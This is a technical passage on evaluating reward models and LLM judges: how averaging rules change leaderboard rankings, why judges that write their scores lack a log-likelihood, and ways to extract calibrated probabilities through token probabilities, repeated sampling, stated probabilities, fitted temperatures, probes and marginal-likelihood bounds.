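Recomputing RewardBench 2 scores with equal weight for every prompt leaves the top three of the 21 listed models unchanged but reorders much of the rest. Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings is about 0.59. Gemini 2.5 Pro drops from fifth to fourteenth because it has the best result in mathematics, a small domain, and the worst result in detecting off-topic answers, the largest domain. Many models have similar scores, so small changes in the average can move them several places.

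In *VL-RewardBench*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) report both averages for 16 judges that assess answers about images. They recommend the macro average because 60% of their 1,250 pairs test whether a judge notices invented details. Changing from micro to macro keeps the top six in order but reshuffles ranks seven to eleven. Gemini 1.5 Pro's lead over GPT-4o shrinks from 1.4 percentage points to 0.1. Gemini is better at spotting invented details and GPT-4o at judging reasoning, so GPT-4o would rank first if the weight of reasoning rose from 33% to 35% and the other two categories shared the rest equally.

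Leaderboards for other kinds of models show the same range of outcomes. *Dual Exam* (2026) compares ten AI agents on 1,088 items, 48% of them about physical tasks such as navigation. When its four domains count equally, GPT 6 Astra stays first, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rises from sixth to second. DeepSeek does unusually well on managing shared resources and on science, two domains with few items.

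The choice between micro and macro averaging can also make almost no difference. *GENEB* (Ledneva, Nuridinov and Kuznetsov, 2026) ranked 40 models of DNA sequences on 100 tasks in 13 categories, and the micro and macro rankings had a correlation of 0.988, although the order of the models varied sharply between categories. *FinTrace* (2026), a test of how language models use financial tools, combines nine measures into a ranking of 13 models. Dropping any one measure, rebalancing the groups of measures or taking the median never changed the order of more than one pair of models.

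Some rules, such as the mean win rate, ignore the size of a lead. The mean win rate is the share of other models that a model beats on a dataset, averaged over the datasets. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many datasets a developer would have to include in training to put a chosen model first, assuming that training on a dataset makes the model the best on it. On a suite of 24 reasoning tasks with 4,507 models, the median was 13 tasks under the ordinary mean and 22 under the mean win rate. A large gain on one dataset can make up for losses on others under the ordinary mean, but the win rate limits how much any one dataset can contribute.

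Mean win rate clearly ranks Lee and colleagues' three models with numerical scores on both measures, with LatentRM at 0.8, MultitaskRM at 0.5 and ScalarRM at 0.2. The ranking no longer depends on the length of the rankings in each dataset or the scale of the losses. But LatentRM's log-likelihood lead of 0.004 on OffsetBias counts as much as its deficit of 0.057 on WildGuard, and its tau win on HelpSteer3 depends on one or two pairs.

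## Why a judge that writes its score has no log-likelihood

A generative judge is a language model, so it computes a probability for every token it writes. But the log-likelihood used to measure reward-model quality is calculated from probabilities of preference labels, not of text.

### What a log-likelihood needs

To have a log-likelihood, a model must give a probability to every label that people could have chosen, not only the one they recorded, and these probabilities must add up to 1. Otherwise, a model could get a perfect log-likelihood by giving 100% to every label.

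For a prompt with four answers, a scalar reward model gives four scores, and the Plackett-Luce formula converts them into probabilities for all 24 strict orders. GenerativeRM, the trained judge in Lee and colleagues' study, also gives four scores, but it writes them as text, and no formula connects them to probabilities.

### A verdict without a probability

The simplest way to turn a written verdict into probabilities is to assign 100% to the judge's choice and 0% to the other answer. A correct verdict then has a log-likelihood of ln(1) = 0, and a wrong one has ln(0), which is minus infinity. One error in 480 pairs makes the average minus infinity, so a judge that is right 99% of the time gets the same average as one that is right 55% of the time.

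In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested GPT-4o on 2,985 pairs of answers. In one test, they had it score each answer from 1 to 9 without written reasoning and took its most likely score. Its accuracy was 84.0%, with ties counted as half right, and its mean squared error was 0.118. These figures imply that it tied about 17% of the pairs and got about 8% wrong. Each wrong verdict has a squared error of 1, but even one would make the log-likelihood minus infinity, because it gives the correct verdict a probability of zero.

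Researchers could avoid the infinity by giving every verdict the same probability, such as 99%. For a judge with 85% accuracy, the result then depends heavily on the probability they choose:

| Probability given to every verdict | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| 85% | −0.423 |
| 99% | −0.699 |
| 99.9% | −1.037 |

Any fixed probability above 50% ranks judges by their accuracy, so the log-likelihood adds no information about which judge is better.

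A written score also doesn't show how likely the judge was to write a different one. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) prove in *TrustJudge* that a judge can give two answers the same written score even though its probabilities for the possible scores differ. Suppose a judge has a 60% chance of writing 4 and a 40% chance of writing 5 for one answer, and a 90% chance of writing 4 and a 10% chance of writing 3 for another. If it always writes the most likely score, both answers get a 4, although their expected scores are 4.4 and 3.9.

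### Written scores need a link function

If a judge writes numerical scores, researchers could put them into the Bradley-Terry formula, but the resulting probability depends on the scale in the judge's instructions. The table shows the same judgment on three scales. It also shows an alternative formula that treats the written scores as the Bradley-Terry strengths, not as their logarithms.

| Scale | Scores for A and B | Probability of A, scores as logarithms | Probability of A, scores as strengths |
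|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 4 and 3.5 | 0.622 | 0.533 |
| 0 to 10 | 8 and 7 | 0.731 | 0.533 |
| 0 to 100 | 80 and 70 | 0.99995 | 0.533 |

If people prefer B, the usual formula gives a loss of 1.31 on the 10-point scale and 10.0 on the 100-point scale. The alternative gives the same probability on all three scales, but that probability depends on where the scale starts. On a scale from −5 to 5, the scores of 8 and 7 become 3 and 2, and the probability of A rises to 60%.

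Scalar reward models don't have this problem because developers train them with the link function. In ScalarRM's training, a score gap of 1 always meant odds of about 2.72 to 1 that the higher-scored answer was preferred, and the loss penalised gaps that were too large or too small. GenerativeRM's reward was Kendall's tau, which depends only on the order of the scores, so the judge got the same reward for correctly scoring two answers 8.1 and 7.9 as for scoring them 9.5 and 2.0. The Bradley-Terry formula turns these gaps into probabilities of 55% and 99.9%, but nothing in the training made either figure accurate.

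Fitting a temperature on labelled pairs would correct for the scale, but the log-likelihood would then measure the judge and the temperature together.

A judge's verdict can also depend on whether it scores answers separately or compares them directly. *TrustJudge* compared the two methods on the same answers, using scores from 1 to 5. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, the methods conflicted on 23.3% of pairs, including those where only one method gave a tie. No link function can make the scores agree with the direct verdicts on the conflicting pairs.

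### The probability of writing a score

The judge's token probabilities don't solve these problems, because they measure how likely the judge is to write a particular score, not how many people prefer the answer. Suppose a judge writes "8.0" as three tokens, with probabilities of 70%, 99% and 60%. Multiplying them gives a 41.6% chance that the judge writes exactly this score.

Researchers could also add up the probabilities of all the texts in which A scores higher than B. The total is the probability that the judge chooses A, which can still differ from the share of people who prefer A. If 70% of people prefer A, a judge makes the best possible choice by always choosing A, but its probability of choosing A is then 100%.

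Training with Kendall's tau encourages this difference. Let r be the probability that the judge ranks A first. With 70% of people preferring A, the judge matches a random person's label with probability 0.7r + 0.3(1 − r), so its expected tau is:

2 × (0.3 + 0.4r) − 1 = 0.8r − 0.4

This is highest at r = 1, whereas the expected log-likelihood is highest at r = 0.7. Training this way therefore pushes the judge toward certainty even when people disagree. GenerativeRM's training also included a small penalty for drifting from the original language model, which could limit the effect.

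Token probabilities also vary with the wording of the question. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B whether a given label applied to a text, and separately whether it did not apply. The probabilities of "yes" to the two questions should add up to 1, but the sums calculated from the first token of the reply were off by an average of 0.293 over 480 pairs of questions. In 196 of those pairs, the model rejected both the statement and its negation.

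Suppose a judge says "yes" with a probability of 30% when asked whether the label applies, and 40% when asked whether the label does not apply. The label then has a probability of 30% based on the first question and 60% based on the second. If the label is correct, the loss is 1.20 using the first question and 0.51 using the second.

Asking Qwen3.8-27B to write its probabilities as numbers reduced the average error to 0.122. For Jev, a commercial model built to output probabilities instead of text, the average error was 0.064. Even a model that outputs probabilities directly can therefore give inconsistent probabilities across different forms of the same question, although its log-likelihood is well defined for each form.

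### Near certainty after written reasoning

A judge's written reasoning often settles the verdict before the judge states it. Wang, Zhang and Choi measured how widely judges spread their probability over the possible scores or verdicts, with and without written reasoning. The table shows the average standard deviation on RewardBench, with the options rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Judge | Task | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
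|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Score one answer | 0.103 | 0.039 |
| GPT-4o | Choose the better answer | 0.065 | 0.002 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Score one answer | 0.101 | 0.060 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Choose the better answer | 0.318 | 0.215 |

Reasoning reduced the spread in every comparison, though Llama-3.1-8B kept much of its uncertainty when choosing between answers.

A judge can show a narrow spread and still reach a different verdict if run again. Suppose 70% of the traces a judge might write favour A and 30% favour B, and each ends in a verdict with a token probability of 99.9%. Any single trace makes the judge look almost certain, but another run could easily reverse the verdict. Estimating the 70% requires averaging over many traces.

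*VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports even more extreme probabilities in judges that check a claim against a source document. These judges write an analysis and a yes-or-no verdict in JSON. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, 99.4% to 100% of the verdict tokens had probabilities above 0.999 on three public tests. On one of them, the fact-checking test FEVER, 95% of the wrong verdicts also had probabilities above 0.999.

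When a judge gives its verdicts probabilities close to 1, each error greatly lowers its log-likelihood. A judge that is right 90% of the time and gives every verdict a probability of 99.9% has an average log-likelihood of −0.692, almost the same as the −0.693 it would get by guessing.

Higher probabilities did not reliably go with correct verdicts. The AUROC was 0.371, 0.523 and 0.511 on the three tests, where 0.5 is no better than chance. For three Qwen3.5 models it was between 0.325 and 0.494 on two of the tests, so wrong verdicts tended to have slightly higher probabilities than correct ones. Qi and colleagues argue that calibration couldn't recover a useful signal because the probabilities hardly vary. This is a smaller problem, because temperature scaling could separate even probabilities near 100%. For example, 0.9991 and 0.99999 correspond to log odds of 7.0 and 11.5.

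These results don't apply to every task. On seven internal tests at Indeed, the job-search company where Qi and colleagues work, GPT-4.1-mini's token probabilities had AUROCs from 0.602 to 0.995. None of the tests involved judging which of two answers people would prefer.

### Models that hide their token probabilities

Developers can read every token probability of an open-weight model they run themselves, but many commercial models don't provide these probabilities. In a March 2026 survey of providers, Qi and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models didn't return them and that OpenAI's reasoning models didn't return them while reasoning was on.

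OpenAI's later guide, *Using GPT-6*, similarly tells developers not to request token probabilities unless they turn reasoning off. Developers can't turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so they can't get token probabilities from those models. They can turn it off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but a judge may reach different verdicts without reasoning, so its probabilities don't describe the judge that developers would normally use.

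Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, a guide to using Claude through OpenAI's software, lists the field for token probabilities as always empty. Google introduced token probabilities for Gemini on its Vertex AI platform in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*), but later removed them from newer models. When J_Kvt asked about this on Google's developer forum (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*), the reply said that the 3.X models intentionally no longer return them.

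Services that do return token probabilities usually give only part of the distribution. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) tested the models available through OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints returned token probabilities, and these covered the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. On a 100-point scale, that leaves at least 80 possible scores without a probability. The values also changed slightly between identical requests, so a log-likelihood based on them would vary from run to run.

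None of this explains the missing values in Lee and colleagues' results. Their judges are based on an open-weight model, so all the token probabilities were available.

### What "not applicable" means

Lee and colleagues call log-likelihood "not applicable" to their generative judges because the scores are text. That is correct when the text alone counts as the judge's output, as it does in their work. Wang, Zhang and Choi are also right that judges naturally provide probabilities over the tokens of a verdict, and they use these probabilities as well as the text.

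A judge gets a log-likelihood once researchers add a rule that turns its output into a probability for every preference label, and the value depends on the rule. Suppose a judge scores A at 8 and B at 7, then names A as the better answer with a token probability of 99.9%. As before, 70% of its possible traces favour A.

| Rule | Log-likelihood if people prefer A | Log-likelihood if people prefer B |
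|---|---|---|
| Give the written verdict 100% | 0 | Minus infinity |
| Put 8 and 7 into the Bradley-Terry formula | −0.313 | −1.313 |
| Put 80 and 70 into the Bradley-Terry formula | −0.00005 | −10.000 |
| Treat 8 and 7 as strengths | −0.629 | −0.762 |
| Use the token probability of the verdict | −0.001 | −6.908 |
| Use the share of traces that favour A | −0.357 | −1.204 |

The choice of rule also changes the measured error of real judges. Wang, Zhang and Choi applied eight rules to the score probabilities that GPT-4o gave without reasoning on MT-Bench, a set of answers with human preferences. The mean squared error ranged from 0.096 to 0.146, although the judge's probabilities were the same for every rule.

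A log-likelihood for a judge therefore describes the judge and the rule together. Researchers need to state the rule and choose it without looking at the test labels. Otherwise they could pick whichever rule makes the judge look best.

Lee and colleagues' hybrids show that generative judges have no log-likelihood because they lack a rule for turning scores into probabilities, not because they are language models. In MultitaskRM, the scoring model starts as a copy of the model that writes the trace, but only the scoring model has a log-likelihood, because it was trained with the Plackett-Luce formula. Lee and colleagues calculate this log-likelihood for one particular trace, so the result depends on which trace is used.

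### Why rank correlation still works

Kendall's tau depends only on the order of the answers, which the written scores already provide. Scores of 8 and 7 for answers A and B put A first, as do scores of 80 and 70. Researchers can therefore test commercial models whose token probabilities are hidden. A wrong verdict also has a limited effect. In a test of 480 pairs, changing one verdict from right to wrong lowers the average tau by about 0.004.

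Researchers still have to decide how to count ties, and the order can change when the judge writes a different trace. A judge that compares answers two at a time may not produce a consistent ranking, because it might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *TrustJudge* found contradictions of this kind, including inconsistent ties, in 15.2% of small sets of answers with Llama-3.1-70B as the judge. Researchers can still calculate Kendall's tau by counting each pair separately, but Spearman correlation needs a single ranking of all the answers.

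## Getting a probability out of an existing judge

Researchers can get a probability from an existing judge by reading its token probabilities, running it repeatedly and counting the verdicts, asking it to write a probability, or fitting a conversion on labelled data. These four methods can give very different probabilities for the same pair of answers.

### Token probabilities

When a judge writes "A" or "B" as its verdict, the usual rule divides each token's probability by the sum of the two. If "A" has 54%, "B" has 36% and all other tokens share 10%, the probability that answer A is preferred is 0.54 / 0.90 = 60%. Several tokens can express the same verdict, so *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) adds up the probabilities of all the tokens for each verdict before dividing.

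To offset position bias, researchers average the probabilities from both orders of the answers. Suppose a judge gives answer A a 90% probability of being better when A comes first and 40% when it comes second. The average is 65%, whereas the two written verdicts would contradict each other and count as a tie.

For a judge that writes scores, researchers read the probability the judge assigns to each possible score. In the earlier example, one answer had a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and the other had a 90% chance of a 4 and a 10% chance of a 3. The average scores are 4.4 and 3.9, which the Bradley-Terry formula turns into a 62% probability that the first answer is better. Another rule uses the probability of superiority, which is the chance that a score drawn for the first answer is higher than one drawn for the second, counting ties as half. The first score is higher 46% of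 the time and tied 54% of the time, so this rule gives 0.46 + 0.54 / 2 = 73%.

Wang, Zhang and Choi compared the average score with the most likely score in 120 cases, covering every combination of four judges, three judging formats and five sets of pairs, with and without written reasoning. The average was more accurate in 92 of them. The table shows four of their rules for GPT-4o on RewardBench, where it scored each answer from 1 to 9 without reasoning.

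| Rule | Accuracy | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely score | 84.0% | 0.118 |
| Average score | 88.0% | 0.102 |
| Average score minus a penalty for possible low scores | 88.4% | 0.100 |
| Probability of superiority | 87.8% | 0.096 |

One rule has the best accuracy and another has the lowest squared error, so the better choice depends on whether a developer needs a verdict or a probability.

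Most of the gain in accuracy comes from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs, and the average score picked the better answer on 72% of those. Replacing a coin toss with 72% accuracy on 17% of pairs adds 3.7 percentage points, close to the full gain of 4. For Llama-3.1-8B, which tied on 35% of pairs, the same calculation gives 6.7 of the 7.1 points gained. A finer scale did not reduce ties between GPT-4o's most likely scores, which rose to 20% of pairs with 99 possible scores instead of 9.

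Written reasoning makes token probabilities less useful because, as the previous section showed, it narrows their spread. When researchers averaged the scores judges gave to answers, leaving out the reasoning improved accuracy in 30 of 40 cases. But small judges often needed reasoning to choose directly between two answers. Without it, Prometheus-2-7B, a model trained as a judge, fell from 75.4% to 33.4% accuracy on MT-Bench. A developer may therefore have to choose between a better verdict and a more informative probability.

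Later studies mostly support averaging. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) compared judges' written scores on a 10-point scale with their average scores and with the probability they gave to "yes" when asked whether an answer was good. Both alternatives usually matched or beat the written scores, by up to 5 percentage points in average accuracy. However, the "yes" probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1 and correlated less well with people's and GPT-4's ratings of single answers. Both methods failed with Prometheus because it did not follow the prompts.

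*JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight judges with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The average score (a "soft" score) usually had a higher rank correlation with people's ratings than the most likely score (a "hard" score). Each of the five scales tested, from 1–3 to 1–100, was best for at least one of the 30 combinations of judge and dataset.

*JudgeMoE* also proves that the average score minimises the expected squared error if the judge's distribution matches the distribution of people's scores. Without that match, averaging still breaks ties, but the average may not be a good estimate.

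Reading token probabilities takes almost no computation beyond a single run of the judge, but many commercial providers withhold them or return them only for the most likely tokens. If a verdict has no recorded probability, researchers must choose a minimum value for it, and that choice affects the result.

### Repeated sampling

If a judge is run ten times with random sampling and favours A in seven of the runs, the estimated probability of A is 70%. This method requires only the judge's text, so it works with commercial models that hide their token probabilities. It also accounts for the different reasoning traces the judge might write.

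Judges vary enough between runs for the votes to carry information. Girrbach and colleagues had 12 judges score each answer ten times. The most consistent judges gave their most frequent score for an answer 70% to 80% of the time, and the least consistent did so 40% to 50% of the time.

If none of ten runs of the judge favours the answer people preferred, that answer's estimated probability is zero and the log-likelihood is minus infinity. A common remedy is to add one vote to each side, which makes the probability 1/12 and the loss ln(12) = 2.485. Adding half a vote to each side instead gives a probability of 0.5/11 and a loss of 3.091.

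With either remedy, the loss depends on the number of runs. The table shows the loss for a judge that gives the same verdict in every run and is right on 90% of pairs, with one vote added to each side.

| Runs per pair | Loss when right | Loss when wrong | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.154 | 1.946 | 0.333 |
| 10 | 0.087 | 2.485 | 0.327 |
| 30 | 0.032 | 3.466 | 0.375 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 4.625 | 0.471 |

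This judge gets its best result from eight runs, because the added votes then happen to give a probability of 9/10, which matches its accuracy. Increasing the number of runs beyond eight makes the judge look worse, although its verdicts never change.

If a judge's verdict varies between runs, estimating its probability from only a few runs raises the loss. Suppose 70% of its runs favour A, and 70% of people do too. The exact probability would give an average loss of 0.611. Estimating it from ten runs, with one vote added to each side, gives an average loss of 0.649, because the count usually isn't seven and the added votes pull the estimate towards 50%. The difference of 0.038 is larger than LatentRM's micro-average lead of 0.022 over MultitaskRM, so ten runs would be too few to compare models that close.

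When a judge gives scores, researchers can average the runs instead of counting votes. Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, sampled five scores for each answer from GPT-4o and compared ways of combining them on BIGGEN-Bench, which has human scores from 1 to 5. The mean correlated at 0.666 with the human scores, compared with 0.648 for the median, 0.647 for the most frequent score and 0.635 for a single run that always chose the most likely token. The mean can express a judgment between 4 and 5, which the other methods usually round to a whole number.

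Averaging also reduces ties. On 500 of Landesberg's prompts, a single score per answer left a tie for first place 99% of the time. Averaging five scores reduced this to 29% and raised the accuracy of the judge's choice from 48.4% to 51.4%.

Scoring each of four answers five times takes 20 runs per prompt. Landesberg simulated a procedure that scores every answer once, then rescores only the top two if their scores are close. It achieved 51.0% accuracy with an average of 7.7 runs per prompt.

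Even with unlimited runs, vote shares still need checking against people's preferences, because a judge that makes the same mistake every time looks certain.

### Asking for a probability

You can also prompt the judge to output the probability that A is better than B. This takes one run and a few tokens, and needs no access to token probabilities.

Landesberg tested this method on 490 pairs, prompting the judge to give only a number between 0 and 1. For comparison, Landesberg calculated a probability from the tokens "A" and "B" when the judge chose an answer. The table groups the pairs by the probability given to A and shows how often A was actually better.

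| Range | Written probability, average | A better | Token probability, average | A better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 17% | 12% | 3% | 31% |
| 20–40% | 29% | 41% | 31% | 57% |
| 40–60% | 43% | 53% | 50% | 38% |
| 60–80% | 69% | 46% | 69% | 36% |
| 80–100% | 88% | 76% | 98% | 61% |

The average error across the five ranges was 0.12 for written probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities. This average gives every range equal weight, but most token probabilities were in the top and bottom ranges, where the errors were 0.37 and 0.29. Weighting each range by its number of pairs would probably increase the average error for token probabilities.

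The difference matters even more for log-likelihood. If every pair in the top range had that range's average probability, the mean loss would be 0.61 for written probabilities and 1.54 for token probabilities, compared with 0.69 for always guessing 50%.

Landesberg attributes the better calibration to deliberation about uncertainty. The prompt allowed no written reasoning, so another possible explanation is that the judge can express doubt with a number but not with a choice between two letters. The written probabilities were still unreliable in parts of the scale. Response A was better less often when the judge gave it a 60–80% chance of being better than when the judge gave it 40–60%, so no correction that keeps the probabilities in the same order could fix every range.

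Other evidence shows that judges often overstate their confidence. In another of Landesberg's tests, the judge gave a 95% confidence interval with each score, but the intervals contained the reference value only 74% of the time. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) asked six judges based on Llama and Qwen models to state their confidence after reasoning. On pairs with human preferences, the expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.120 to 0.195.

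The same judges looked much better calibrated on the easier RewardBench, with errors between 0.007 and 0.078. High stated confidence adds little calibration error when most verdicts are right. A judge that always reports 95% confidence has an error of 0.02 on a test where it is right 93% of the time, and 0.25 on one where it is right 70% of the time. Good calibration on an easy benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a judge is less confident when it is wrong.

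As with unanimous votes, researchers must also replace a written 0 or 1 with a less extreme probability.

### Fitting a link function

With some labelled pairs, researchers can learn how much a gap between a judge's written scores means. Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, did this for eight open-weight judges, using votes from Chatbot Arena. Each judge scored both answers from 1 to 10 on six criteria, such as helpfulness and factuality. Kargi and Salinas averaged the six score gaps, repeated the process with the answers in the opposite order, and averaged the two results. They then converted the final gap s into a probability:

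P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βs))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with an added parameter, β, equal to 1 divided by the temperature. Kargi and Salinas chose the β that maximised the log-likelihood of people's votes, excluding ties. To test the method on a new model, they fitted β without any votes involving that model. The fitted value was nearly the same whichever model they left out, which suggests it does not depend on a few unusual votes.

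All eight values of β were between 0.36 and 0.60, so the plain Bradley-Terry formula would have made every judge overconfident. For Qwen3-32B, fitting β reduced the calibration error from 0.14 to 0.03.

Kargi and Salinas mainly wanted to estimate Elo ratings, which summarise how often each model wins, for 55 language models. A model with a 100-point lead has a 64% chance of winning. The usual method counts each verdict as a full win, loss or tie, while their method, Soft-Elo, uses the fitted probabilities. The table shows the results for four judges.

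| Judge | β | Probability from a 1-point score gap | Average Elo error, usual method | Average Elo error, Soft-Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.36 | 59% | 63.4 | 17.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.41 | 60% | 43.9 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.50 | 62% | 27.5 | 16.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.60 | 65% | 46.0 | 13.6 |

Across all eight judges, the average error fell from 45.9 to 17.9 points. The order of the models barely changed, with the Spearman correlation moving by at most 0.012 for any judge. The usual method had ranked the models well but exaggerated the distances between them, because it counted a narrow win the same as a decisive one.

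The same procedure can give a log-likelihood for a judge that writes scores. Researchers fit β on one set of labelled pairs and calculate the log-likelihood on another. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, so ties no longer need a separate rule. Finite scores never give a probability of exactly zero.

Like any single temperature, β can't correct some errors, such as a judge's preference for answers from related models. Kargi and Salinas also report failures with Qwen judges on other collections of votes, and recommend rechecking the calibration whenever the data change.

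### Training a probe

A probe is a small model that predicts something from another model's internal activations, the numbers that model computes while processing text. Radharapu and colleagues trained linear probes on a judge's activations at the last token of its output to predict whether its verdict was correct. They did not change the judge.

The probes were trained with the Brier score on PPE, a benchmark by Frick and colleagues, then tested on new PPE items and two other benchmarks. The table compares the ECE of three methods for two of the judges. The vote share comes from ten runs.

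| Judge | Test | Stated confidence | Vote share | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | PPE, human preferences | 0.121 | 0.223 | 0.047 |
| | PPE, correctness | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.025 |
| | JudgeBench | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
| | RewardBench | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |
| Qwen 32B | PPE, human preferences | 0.194 | 0.065 | 0.077 |
| | PPE, correctness | 0.108 | 0.137 | 0.028 |
| | JudgeBench | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.059 |
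| | RewardBench | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |

The probe was best on most tests and needed about a tenth of the computation of voting. On RewardBench it was the worst of the three for both judges, because it was underconfident. One likely reason is that the probe learned how often the judge errs on PPE, and the judge errs less on RewardBench. Fitting a temperature on a few RewardBench pairs could correct some of the underconfidence.

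To get a preference probability, researchers can take the probe's estimate that the judge is correct and assign it to the answer the judge chose. If the judge chooses A and the probe estimates an 80% chance that this is correct, A gets 80%. If the probe estimates 30%, A gets 30% and B gets 70%, which reverses the verdict. Unlike a positive temperature, a probe can therefore change a judge's accuracy and rank correlation.

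Gulati and Wunder compared a probe with the judge's token probabilities on a related task, in which three language models checked their own solutions to mathematics problems. In all six combinations of model and dataset, a person reviewing only the 5% of solutions with the lowest confidence would see more of the wrong solutions by using the probe than by using the token probabilities. The difference ranged from 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points of all wrong solutions, with a median of 7.4.

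The probes did worse when Gulati and Wunder trained them on one dataset and tested them on the other. The models' numerical precision and the length limit on their solutions also changed, so the change of dataset may not explain the whole drop in performance. The result still suggests that developers should train and test a probe under the conditions in which they plan to use it.

A probe requires access to the judge's activations, which commercial services generally don't provide. It also needs more labels than fitting β does. A linear probe has a separate weight for each activation it uses, often thousands, so it can overfit a small set of labels that would be enough to estimate β, a single number.

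### The judge and the reading rule

Any log-likelihood for a judge also depends on the rule used to read the judge's output. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows how much that rule can matter. Xie, Zhao and colleagues asked Qwen3 models whether answers met specific criteria and read each model's output in three ways. The scores below measure agreement with GPT-4o's labels. For PointRubric, the metric is weighted accuracy. For RaR-Science-Static, it is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to "yes" and "no" labels.

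| Model | Test | Written verdict | Token probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | PointRubric | 0.518 | 0.766 | 0.875 |
| | RaR-Science-Static | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 |
| Qwen3-8B | PointRubric | 0.888 | 0.907 | 0.914 |
| | RaR-Science-Static | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 |

A probe on the smaller model beats the larger model's written verdicts on RaR-Science-Static by a wide margin. But the comparison favors the probe, because Xie and colleagues trained it on GPT-4o's labels, while the other two methods used no labels. They also tuned the probe's cutoff between "yes" and "no" on development data but fixed the cutoff for token probabilities at 50%.

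Training the 1.7B model itself on GPT-4o's verdicts raised the score of its written verdicts to 0.902 on PointRubric, above the original model's probe at 0.875. On RaR-Science-Static the score rose to 0.708, still well below the probe. The labels therefore account for some of the probe's lead, but probably not all of it.

Comparing a judge with a scalar reward model raises the same problem. Training has already set the scalar model's scale, so a comparison with an unadjusted judge would mainly reflect the judge's unset scale. But if researchers calibrate only the judge, on labels from the same source as the test, they give it an advantage.

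A fair comparison would give the judge and the scalar model the same calibration labels and fit the same kind of correction to each, such as a single temperature. Researchers would choose the prompt, the number of runs and the rule for reading a probability from the judge's output before looking at the test labels, then calculate both log-likelihoods on the same held-out items. If the judge also gets a probe, the scalar model should get an equally flexible correction.

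For Lee and colleagues' trained judge, this would mean dividing its written scores by a fitted temperature and putting the results into the Plackett-Luce formula. For the three test sets with two answers per prompt, the earlier limit for a model whose score gaps are all the same size can give a rough estimate.

| Test set | Judge's accuracy, from tau | Judge's limit with equal gaps | ScalarRM's reported log-likelihood |
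|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 73.5% | −0.578 | −0.436 |
| WildGuard | 87.9% | −0.369 | −0.109 |
| OffsetBias | 85.1% | −0.421 | −0.221 |

The judge could beat these limits if its larger gaps tended to be on the pairs it ordered correctly. ScalarRM's larger gaps did tend to be on such pairs, and it beat its own equal-gap limits by 0.044 to 0.096. With the same improvement, the judge would still be behind ScalarRM on all three sets, even before ScalarRM is calibrated. Averaging the judge's scores over several runs might narrow the difference, but would take several times the compute.

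## Judges trained to maximise a likelihood

Developers can train the judge itself to give high probabilities to the observed preference labels, instead of fitting a conversion to a finished judge. If the judge reasons before giving a verdict, the training has to account for all the reasoning traces it might write.

### The marginal likelihood

Suppose a judge writes a reasoning trace and then gives each possible label a probability that depends on the trace. The marginal likelihood of a label is its probability averaged over every trace the judge might write, with likelier traces counting for more:

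P(label) = sum over all traces of P(trace) × P(label given the trace)

The share of runs that favour an answer, from the previous section, estimates the special case in which every trace gives one answer 100%.

Nobody can calculate this sum exactly, because it has a term for every possible trace, as Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible traces of 100 tokens. Researchers can estimate the sum by sampling traces from the judge and averaging the label's probability given each one.

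The order of averaging and taking logarithms matters. Suppose a judge writes one of two traces with equal probability, and the correct label has a probability of 0.9 after one and 0.1 after the other. The marginal likelihood is 0.5, and its logarithm is −0.693. Averaging the logarithms instead gives (−0.105 − 2.303) / 2 = −1.204. A developer who averages the judge's probabilities over many runs before taking the logarithm gets a log-likelihood close to −0.693, while one who runs the judge once per item gets −1.204 on average.

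### A lower bound for training

The average logarithm can never exceed the logarithm of the average. This is Jensen's inequality, and for logarithms it has a short proof. The logarithm curve bends downwards, so it never rises above its tangent lines. Let p be the label's probability under one trace and m its average over all traces. The tangent at m gives:

ln(p) ≤ ln(m) + (p − m) / m

Averaging both sides over the traces removes the last term, because p − m averages to zero. What remains is:

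average of ln(p) ≤ ln(m)

The two sides are equal only if every trace gives the label the same probability.

The left side is useful in training because the logarithm computed from a single sampled trace is an unbiased estimate of it. The right side has no such simple estimate, since the logarithm of a mean over a few traces is too low on average. Developers therefore often maximise the left side, which is a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood.

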